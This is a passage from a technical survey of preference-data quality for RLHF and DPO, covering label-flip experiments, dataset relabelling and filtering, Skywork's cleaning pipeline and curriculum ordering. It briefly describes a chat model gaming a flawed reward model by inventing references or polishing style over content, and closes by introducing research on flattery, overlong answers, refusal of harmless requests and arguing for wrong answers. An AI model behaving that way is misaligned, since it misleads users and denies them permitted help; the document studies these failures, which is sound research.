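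These results suggest a risk in Skywork's procedure, which saved time on objective questions by having language models mark answers as correct or incorrect before annotators looked at them. In the DeepMind experiment, people who saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score followed it too often. Yet Skywork's full protocol produced a clearly better reward model. The results probably differ because DeepMind tested sentences on which the model was less accurate than people, while Skywork used models heavily for mathematics and code, where its researchers considered them more reliable than the annotators. Deferring to a more accurate model improves the labels on average, but any mistakes that annotators accept enter the dataset as human judgments.

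## Experiments that corrupt, filter or relabel the data

Researchers can test how much label quality matters without hiring annotators by altering an existing dataset and training the same model again. They may reverse some labels, remove some pairs or correct suspected mistakes. Because the training method stays fixed, they can attribute any difference in the result to the data.

### Reversing labels at random

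For the simulation in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They had a model with 770 million parameters write eight answers to each prompt, paired the answers, and used the scores to label the better answer in each pair. They then introduced errors into 5% to 50% of the labels, trained the smaller model on the pairs with DPO, and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer scored higher after training than before.

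Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points above 40%. Models trained with 45% errors still beat their starting versions more often than not, but those trained with 50% errors did worse than their starting versions. This fits the formula for how many more labels are needed when some are flipped at random. That number also rises steeply near a flip rate of 50%, from 25 times as many at 40% to 100 times as many at 45%.

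Gao and colleagues compared uniformly random errors with two kinds that occur mostly on close pairs. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. None of the three consistently favoured a particular kind of answer, so this result doesn't extend to biases that annotators share.

Removing close pairs helped against the two kinds of error that are more common on those pairs, even when the filter discarded more than half the data. It didn't help against uniform errors, which are just as common on clear pairs. Very strict filters removed too much data. Real developers would probably benefit less, because this filter used the true scores to decide which pairs were close.

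*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar test with a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by a language model. The table shows win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good. The methods in the last two rows use the model's own scores during training to identify doubtful labels. One is the paper's own method, and the other comes from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026).

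| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust loss, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative loss, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The robust loss undid part of the damage. The conservative loss did worse than no correction, which is expected, since it shrinks the scores a second time.

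The last two methods stayed above 50% at every flip rate, though neither found most of the flipped labels. The reliability-weighted method flagged about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections as if at random, with 20% of its correction falling on flipped pairs when 20% of labels were flipped. Cho and colleagues report better detection in one of their own tests, where their method ranked a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO with no labels flipped, so some of their advantage must come from something other than finding flipped labels, perhaps from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or from keeping the model from fitting every label too closely.

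Cho and colleagues' own results look more dramatic, with win rates of 27% for the robust loss and 62% for PLC-DPO when 30% of labels were flipped. But the test set had only 80 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 points. PLC-DPO also scored higher with 20% of labels flipped (71%) than with 5% (67%), probably by chance.

### Reversing labels according to content

Theory predicts that random label flips weaken the preferences a model learns, while a shared bias changes their direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* includes a simulation that separates the two effects. Each simulated answer is a list of features, and the true preference is a weighted sum of them. A fitted model can be wrong about the overall size of the weights, which makes its preferences too weak or too strong, or about their direction, which means the features are weighted wrongly relative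 to each other. The table shows the error in direction, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

| Method | Random flips | Flips linked to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Robust loss | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Random flips increased the directional error too, because they leave less usable information in a dataset of limited size. More data would reduce this part of the error. Linking the flips to an irrelevant feature raised the error by another half. The robust loss corrected the size of the weights but not their direction, and even the best method barely improved on ordinary DPO.

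Xu and colleagues tested content-dependent flips on a real language model, the small Pythia-1B. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, the second of which is a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers differ sharply in style. Besides comparing training losses at a 40% flip rate, they report how ordinary DPO performed at each rate. In the table, accuracy is how often the trained model's implied scores ranked correctly labelled test pairs in the right order. Win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3 rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, with ties counted as half.

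| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, reversing 10% of the labels left accuracy at 94% but made the model's answers worse than before training. Xu and colleagues suggest that models overfit more easily when chosen and rejected answers come from such different sources. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, a model trained with 40% of labels reversed could hardly distinguish better answers from worse ones, yet it still won 64% of comparisons. Perhaps both answers in a typical UltraFeedback pair are better than what a small model writes, so imitating either one helps. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, both measures fell as the share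 of reversed UltraFeedback labels rose from 20% to 40%, with accuracy dropping from 74% to 65% and win rate from 63% to 56%.

### What accuracy leaves out

Reward models often keep most of their accuracy when some training labels are flipped. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but this overstates the robustness of the model that kept only 79%. The models still ranked most pairs correctly, but with much less certainty, as their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

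This loss of certainty matters because RLHF uses the size of a score as well as the order. The ideal result of RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to

e^(score / β)

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which is a score gap of 2.0. With 20% random flips, the recorded rate falls to 73% and the learned gap to about 1.0. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, so its accuracy is the same. But if β is 1, training on the correct labels makes A 7.4 times as likely relative to B as it was before, while training on the noisy labels makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

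Low accuracy can have causes other than wrong labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that Shen and colleagues' reward model, based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored below 55% on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, close to guessing, after training on UltraFeedback or on Anthropic's data. Nvidia's researchers attribute the low scores to labeling errors. Those errors are probably not the whole explanation, since flipping another 30% of labels usually did limited damage to accuracy. The hard comparisons are between a good answer and a great one, and the training data may have contained few such pairs.

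Nvidia's own comparison shows that the data matter. Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% on the same category after training on any of three older datasets, including Anthropic's, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2. However, the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in how carefully they were labeled.

### Relabelling Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's dataset is a good candidate for correction because its crowdworkers often disagreed with the company's researchers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on it, changing only the order of the examples, and averaged the ten models' scores for each answer. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score, even though the models had trained on labels that favoured the other answer.

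Some pairs were nearly tied. In one, a user asked for help with a running routine, and one answer asked what kind of running the user liked while the other asked what kind of programme. The average gap was 0.003.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the method on separate pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of those with the most negative gaps.

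They then sorted the training data by gap, divided it into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two parts with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Most of the useful information was in the other six parts. Reversing the labels in the lowest two parts made them useful too.

*RLTHF (2025)* extends the test to the chat model. It reverses 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those in OpenAI's summary comparisons, using a reward model to choose which ones. On both datasets, DPO improved the model more with these reversals than with the original labels.

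This kind of relabelling makes a dataset more consistent with its dominant pattern, so it can't remove a bias that most of Anthropic's crowdworkers shared, such as a preference for longer answers. GPT-4 is a partly independent check, but it could have the same bias.

Reversing a label also can't fix a pair in which both answers are wrong. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of Anthropic's dataset and judged over 40% of the chosen answers inaccurate. The sample is small, but even a 25% error rate would be a serious problem if a model is meant to learn facts from these answers.

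### Remove the pair or reverse it?

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They applied each one to four datasets, tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers, trained it further with DPO, and scored its new answers with a reward model not used for cleaning. The best method overall relied on votes from six public reward models. If more than half scored the rejected answer higher, the researchers either removed the pair or reversed its label.

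| Dataset | Average score, no cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped only on Anthropic's. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that included no information about the products. A model learns little from either answer to such a prompt, so reversing the label doesn't help. Some of the suspect labels were also correct.

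Removal usually helped with other base models and training losses too. With the robust loss, for example, removal raised the average score on all four datasets, so a developer that uses such a loss can still gain from cleaning the data.

Some of the other results are less certain. For methods that need a cut-off, Yeh and Li tried several between 10% and 40% and reported the best, which makes those methods look better than they would in practice. Yeh and Li also couldn't count how many errors each method caught, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong.

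A developer with several labels for each pair can filter by disagreement instead. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs where even these three were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average judgment was no preference. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. As with any filter for disagreement, this increase alone doesn't show that a reward model learns more from the remaining pairs.

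### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train Skywork-Reward-V2. They started with about a million pairs, which they processed in eight rounds:

1. People checked a small set of pairs.
2. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked one.
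4. They looked for new pairs that resembled its mistakes and uncertain answers, and labelled those in the next round.

In the fourth step, each mistake brings in up to eight similar pairs. A correct prediction with probability *p* brings in 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a prediction at 0.7 brings in three.

The second stage covered the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement. A pair could keep its label if the best reward model so far agreed with that label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter.

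In tests of individual steps, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points over the starting reward model in one round, while language models alone raised it by 0.1 points. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out, so a modest number of human judgments also improved many machine labels.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not produce a better reward model, whereas scores kept rising as the researchers added cleaned pairs. In an early version of the project, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

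Liu and colleagues also had success with reversal. They reversed the labels on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li probably got the opposite result because they chose pairs differently. They used public reward models as they were, while Liu and colleagues used human-checked labels at every stage. Removing a correctly labeled pair does little harm, but reversing its label adds a new error to the data.

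### Are small, carefully chosen sets enough?

The best-known case for quality over quantity comes from instruction tuning. In 2023, a team led by Meta researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, LIMA, on only 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers, with no preference data. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In tests with a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but using 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

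LIMA's test prompts were mostly general requests of the kind people send to a chatbot. LIMA's result supports the idea that a pre-trained model needs few examples to learn the form of a helpful answer. It is much weaker evidence about skills such as difficult mathematics, which the model may not have learned in pre-training.

Two of the cleaning methods that Yeh and Li tested resemble LIMA's approach, since they keep only about 6,000 prompts. One favours complex prompts and the other varied ones. On three of the four datasets, selecting for variety gave a higher average score than using all the data. The score rose from 6.00 to 6.77 on Anthropic's dataset, but fell from 4.11 to 3.91 on UltraFeedback. The main comparison doesn't include 6,000 prompts chosen at random, so part of the gain may have come from training on less data rather than from the selection.

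How much a reward model gains from more data depends on the test. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs from the training dataset kept rising as the dataset grew, by as much as 4.7 points per doubling for PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic. Whether a dataset covers what the developer wants to test can matter more than its size.

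### Why a better reward model may not give a better chat model

Most of these experiments measure a reward model's accuracy or a chat model's win rate. Neither directly measures how often a chat model refuses, how long its answers are or whether they are true.

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even inversely with the performance of models trained or selected with the reward model.

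*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes that many benchmarks create the worse answer artificially, for example by altering a good one or changing the prompt to force an error. But during RLHF, a reward model has to score the chat model's natural mistakes, which can be harder to spot.

The type of error a reward model makes matters as well as the number. A reward model that is wrong on only 10% of test pairs but always gives high scores to invented references can be worse to train against than one that is wrong on 20%, with its mistakes scattered across all kinds of answers. A chat model can raise its score every time by inventing a reference, but it has no similarly reliable way to exploit scattered mistakes.

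Writing style is one source of shared bias. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but on a set of comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it was right only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. A chat model trained with it could learn to improve the style of its answers while making their content worse. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million cleaned pairs scored 86.5% on the same set. Careful checking can therefore reduce a shared bias that extra votes from similar annotators would not, although the two models also differ in base model and amount of data.

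Evaluations of the finished chat model can also conflict. When Yeh and Li removed the 20% of UltraFeedback pairs that their reward models scored as least reliable, GPT-4o rated the new model's answers at least as good as the original's on 68% of prompts. The 68% includes ties, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. The average reward score, however, fell from 4.11 to 3.89.

Judges can also have the same biases as the training data. Cho and colleagues mainly compared answers with a Skywork reward model, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same one. If that model favours a certain style, a training method that encourages the style will appear to repair flipped labels. Cho and colleagues checked some of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also preferred PLC-DPO's answers to ordinary DPO's, in 57% of 200 comparisons on one test set and 61%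 of 80 on another.

*Wait, that's not an option* raises the unconfirmed possibility that the inaccurate chosen answers in Anthropic's data make models worse at noticing when a multiple-choice question has no correct option. A direct test would train one model on the original answers and another on corrected ones, then count how often each picks a wrong option instead of pointing out that none is right.

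## Experiments that change the order of training

Instead of filtering or relabelling preference pairs, developers can change the order in which the model sees them, usually by starting with the easy ones. Machine-learning researchers call this curriculum learning and have studied it since at least 2009. The experiments below all use data that had already been collected, so they don't test Llama 2's staged prompts, which changed what annotators wrote.

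### Three ways to measure difficulty

A pair can be hard in different ways:

- The score gap is the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. A small gap means a close comparison.
- Prompt difficulty is how much skill or knowledge the request demands, whatever the two answers look like.
- Held-out loss is the DPO loss on a pair that the model didn't train on. If it is high, learning from other pairs didn't help the model predict this one.

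Whichever measure a developer picks, the procedure is the same:

1. Give every pair a difficulty value.
2. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest.
3. Keep the whole list, or cut it at some point to leave out the hardest pairs.
4. Divide the list into stages and train on them in turn, shuffling only within a stage.

Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Ratings | Score gap | Prompt difficulty (1–10) | Held-out loss |
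|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Peru: "Lima" against "Cusco" | 9 and 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Birthday message for an aunt: two warm messages | 8 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Proof that √2 is irrational: a sound proof against a subtly circular one | 9 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Design for a drug trial with 40 patients: two competent plans | 7 and 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.68 |

Sorting by score gap gives the order capital, proof, trial, birthday. Sorting by prompt difficulty gives capital, birthday, proof, trial, and sorting by held-out loss gives capital, birthday, trial, proof. The proof comes second by score gap because the rater noticed the flaw, but last by held-out loss because the model failed to detect it.

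A developer can combine two measures by placing the pairs in a grid, with prompt difficulty along one side and score gap along the other. The developer can then train on all the easy prompts before any harder ones, or on all the wide gaps before any narrower ones. Two other routes move diagonally through the grid, so both kinds of difficulty rise together, and differ only in which rises first. The choice of route is one more thing to tune, and a team that tries all four and reports the best will tend to overstate the benefit of ordering.

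### Curri-DPO: four ranked answers

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow introduced Curri-DPO, an early curriculum for preference pairs, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024). They started from prompts with several answers each. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which builds on the method, a person or a judge such as GPT-4 ranks four answers from best to worst. The best answer paired with the worst makes an easy pair, with the third a medium pair, and with the second a hard pair. The model trains on the easy pairs first, then the medium ones, then the hard ones.

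Pattnaik and colleagues report win rates of 90.7%, 87.1% and 87.9% for Curri-DPO on three test sets, with gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO. Curri-DPO trains on three pairs per prompt and standard DPO on one, so the two methods differ in the amount of data as well as the order of training.

Curri-DPO also changes the reference model, the fixed copy against which DPO measures how far the trained model has moved. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference. This returns all of DPO's implied scores to zero, because they compare the trained model with the reference. When the gap on a pair has reached 2.0, DPO weights that pair's gradient by only 0.12. After the reset, the gap is 0 and the weight for a similar pair is 0.50. The reset therefore lets the model move further from its starting point regardless of the order of the pairs, and a comparison with standard DPO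 can't separate this effect from that of the order.

Curri-DPO ranks difficulty only within each prompt, so one prompt's "easy" pair can have a smaller score gap than another's "hard" pair. For example, the easy pair has a gap of 1.5 if a prompt's answers score 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, while the hard pair has a gap of 3 if they score 9, 6, 4 and 2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* therefore puts all pairs on a single scale. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) describes a similar method for image generators, in which a reward model ranks the images for each prompt and training starts with pairs far apart in the ranking.

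### Does the order matter, or only which pairs remain?

A direct test of training order has to compare sorted pairs with the same pairs in random order. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla.

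They first checked that a pair's difficulty is stable. For each of 300 test pairs, they noted the training step after which the model's implied score gap stayed above 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability for the recorded choice. Across 40 training runs with different models and subsets of the data, the models learned the pairs in much the same order.

Finding that step for a whole dataset would take too much computation, so they used held-out loss instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three losses. The ranking by average loss closely matched the order in which models had learned the pairs, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. The six training runs on half the data took about as much computation as three runs on all of it.

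Gao and colleagues then compared three ways of training:

- all pairs in random order
- all pairs from easiest to hardest
- only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla's set, in random order.

In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. The easy pairs gave similar results whether they were sorted or shuffled, so order itself made little difference. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The researchers tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) for random order and reused it for the other two, so the comparison didn't put random order at a disadvantage.

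Their final method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to hard. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with a GPT-4 model as judge. The adjusted figures correct for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B, adjusted | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, adjusted | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
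| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO with suspect labels reversed | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO gained more on the raw measure than on the adjusted one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to produce longer answers, which probably explains part of the raw gain. The adjusted gains of 12 and 6.7 points are still large for a method that discards half the data.

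### Are hard pairs too hard or wrongly labelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. To test the simpler explanation that many of these pairs are mislabeled, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla's pairs, and performance declined just as it had with the original labels.

This rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because reversing them would then have helped. The labels could still have been close to random, as they would be for near-ties, because reversing a set of labels that is half wrong leaves it half wrong. The experiment also used the cleaner of the two datasets. The decline was larger on the other, UltraFeedback, which other researchers had already found to contain mislabelled pairs.

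Results across model sizes better support the researchers' explanation. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. If the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, a larger model should benefit no more from them than a smaller one, though larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when trained on an order taken from the 3-billion-parameter model than on its own order, so difficulty depends partly on the model.

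They also considered whether the model forgot the easy pairs while it trained on the hard ones. Mixing random pairs into every batch should have prevented that, but it brought no improvement.

### Training on close pairs with a different loss

A developer can keep pairs whose answers have similar scores but train on them last, with a different method. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO is particularly likely to make even the chosen answer less probable when the two answers are nearly alike. Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by score gap and uses DPO for those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to instruction tuning for the remaining 7,387 pairs of UltraFeedback (about 12%), training the model to imitate the chosen answer.

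They tested several versions on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, cut-off raised to 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |
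| MixDPO, two groups of pairs swapped | 8.7% | 30.3% | – |

MixDPO won clearly on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, so Pang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe it as consistently better on all three of their benchmarks. (On the third, MT-Bench, it scored 6.17 out of 10 against 5.94 for DPO.)

The method also depends heavily on the cut-off the developer chooses. With a cut-off of 1.5, the method used half of the pairs for imitation, and the model's raw win rate fell below that of the starting model. In the last row, the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth to simulate errors in the ratings. This erased the whole adjusted gain over DPO.

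Selective DPO did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Its adjusted win rate was slightly below DPO's, which suggests that most of its raw gain came from longer answers. On a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned for chat, it won only 1.1% of comparisons, against 20.3% for DPO. A result this low looks more like a failed run or an unsuitable difficulty ranking than a fair measure of the method. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Selective DPO and MixDPO had the same raw win rate of 5.6%, so dropping the hard pairs worked as well there as imitating them.

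Pang and colleagues report that sorting alone also improved on random order, contrary to the near-null result above. Their main comparison can't resolve the disagreement because its DPO model came from another team's public release, while they chose MixDPO's learning rate from several options. Their standard errors cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs.

### How the learning rate can decide the result

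Most training runs lower the learning rate as they proceed. Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule by default, in which the rate after a fraction *t* of the run is

rate(t) = ½ × (1 + cos πt) × starting rate

Excluding any warm-up, the first half of such a run accounts for 82% of the total learning rate, and the last tenth for 0.2%. If the data are sorted from easy to hard in a single run, the hardest tenth therefore has almost no effect on the model. Sorting largely excludes these pairs from training, while shuffling gives them their full share of the learning rate. This could explain why sorting sometimes beats shuffling, even if the order itself doesn't help the model learn. MixDPO avoids part of the problem by training on close pairs in a separate phase.

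Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, worked out the best order of training examples and the best learning rate together for a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes. Part of each input determines the class, and the rest is irrelevant noise with variance Δ. The network has to learn which part is relevant. Half of the examples are easy (Δ = 0) and half are hard (Δ = 2).

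Its error rate depends on two quantities. One is *a*, the cosine similarity between the network's weights on the relevant part and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The other is *b*, the size of its weights on the irrelevant part relative to those on the relevant part. For this kind of classifier,

error = arccos(a / √(1 + Δb²)) / π

| *a* | *b* | Error on easy examples | Error on hard examples | Average |
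|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 16.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 6.4% | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The network can improve by aligning its useful weights better or by shrinking its useless ones. At a constant learning rate, starting with hard examples favoured alignment, while starting with easy ones kept the useless weights small. The best schedule balanced the two by going from easy to hard and back to easy. Mignacco and Mori also tested this schedule on a more realistic task, recognising objects in cluttered photographs, where it beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training.

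The best order depended on the other training settings. Under strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps all weights small, the useless weights shrank anyway and hard-to-easy order worked best. When the researchers optimised the learning rate along with the order, easy-to-hard order was best in every case they considered, and the error was much lower than with any constant rate. The optimal rate rose at first, declined gradually and then dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples.

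An experiment that finds one order better at a single learning rate may therefore show only that the order suits that rate. Gao and colleagues tried higher and lower learning rates, and hard pairs still hurt performance. But they changed the rate for the whole run, so they did not test whether lowering it when the hard pairs arrived would have helped.

The theory does not cover wrong labels, because its hard examples have noisy inputs but correct labels. It also assumes a single-layer network that sees each example once. It is better evidence that order and learning rate interact than that any particular schedule suits a language model.

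### CurriPO: ordering users instead of pairs

The strongest evidence that order matters comes from work on a different problem, giving each of many users a robot that moves the way that user likes. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a separate reward model on each user's comparisons, then asked in which order to optimise the reward models. The robots were simulated, and the users were scripts with a preferred speed and, in some tests, a preferred energy use or height.

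A script's satisfaction falls exponentially with the squared distance from its target. For a robot that can barely move, running slightly faster makes almost no difference to a user who wants a sprint, so reinforcement learning has little to build on. The method, CurriPO, reaches such users through others who want something in between:

1. Test every saved version of the robot's controller against every user's reward model.
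2. Set aside users whom no version yet serves reasonably well.
3. Among the rest, pick the user with the lowest score.
4. Start from the version that suits this user best, train it on the user's reward model and save the result.
5. Repeat, then give each user the saved version that their own reward model scores highest.

In an experiment with 100 users who had preferences about the speed of a simulated two-legged runner, sharing intermediate training steps among users cut training time from 22 hours to 1.6. Average satisfaction was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 when each user's training started from scratch. The score of the worst-served user rose from 0.001 to 0.235.

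Kim and Choi also included the control that many curriculum studies need. They shuffled the order of the intermediate reward models but kept the models and the amount of training for each the same.

| Target speed | Random order | CurriPO's order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.613 |
| 3.75 | 0.212 | 0.559 |
| 4.5 | 0.159 | 0.433 |
| 4.75 | 0.147 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.445 |

Random order did worse at every target speed, and the gap was larger at higher speeds. Extra training did not make up for the lack of a staged order. At a target speed of 5, satisfaction was only 0.001 even after 3.2 million steps of training from scratch.

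This result doesn't transfer directly to DPO. A robot can learn to sprint from rewards only if it sometimes comes close to sprinting, so it needs easier tasks first. In DPO, the model learns from both answers in a pair even if it would never have produced either. RLHF on a chat model is closer to the robot's situation, because the reward model scores only what the chat model writes. If the chat model never writes a correct proof, rewards for correct proofs can't teach it much, and training on easier problems first might help it write one.

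### What carries over to human-labelled pairs

In the main tests of DPO, language models both labeled the training pairs and judged the results. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback and in Argilla's set have a score gap below 1.0, and a different AI rater could easily order many of them differently. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) came closer to human data by using hotel managers' replies to online reviews as the chosen answers. GPT-4 wrote the worse answers, and the model trained on the pairs with the greatest contrast first. It had a 71.8% win rate in people's overall assessments, but the curriculum was one of four components, so this figure doesn't show how much the order contributed.

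Human comparisons rarely come with a rating for each answer. The obvious substitute is to order pairs by preference strength, training on "significantly better" pairs first and near-ties last. However, preference strength has only a few levels, and annotators may use them differently. MixDPO's sensitivity to swapped pairs suggests that such inconsistencies could matter. Held-out loss requires no ratings, so it is the easiest measure to apply to old datasets that record only which answer was preferred.

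The case for treating near-ties differently is probably stronger with human labels. Llama 2's reward model could barely predict annotators' weakest preferences, so DPO on such pairs may mostly push the model in random directions. Training the model to imitate the chosen answer is safer if both answers are good, because picking the wrong one then does little harm. If both are bad, the model learns to write bad answers. A developer would need to know how good the answers are, as well as how much they differ in quality.

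Dropping pairs by held-out loss can remove minority preferences along with labelling mistakes, and tests on AI-labelled data are unlikely to reveal this. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a formal style and 30% a playful one, and a model predicts those proportions exactly. Its loss is 0.36 on a majority label and 1.20 on a minority label. Removing the 30% of pairs with the highest loss would delete every label favouring the playful style, and the remaining data would show complete agreement. Before discarding high-loss pairs, a developer could have several annotators judge a sample of them again to see how many are mistakes and how many are minority preferences.

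## Behaviour of released models traced to what raters rewarded

Users of chat models often complain that the models flatter them, write too much, refuse harmless requests or argue convincingly for wrong answers. Researchers have blamed all four habits on human ratings, from paid annotators and from ordinary users who vote on answers. This explanation requires that raters favoured the habit in the training data and that training on their ratings made it stronger. Observing a released model does not establish either point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that model evaluations show where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it.

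### How researchers find out what raters rewarded

One method starts from a list of suspected features. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a formula to the annotators' choices:

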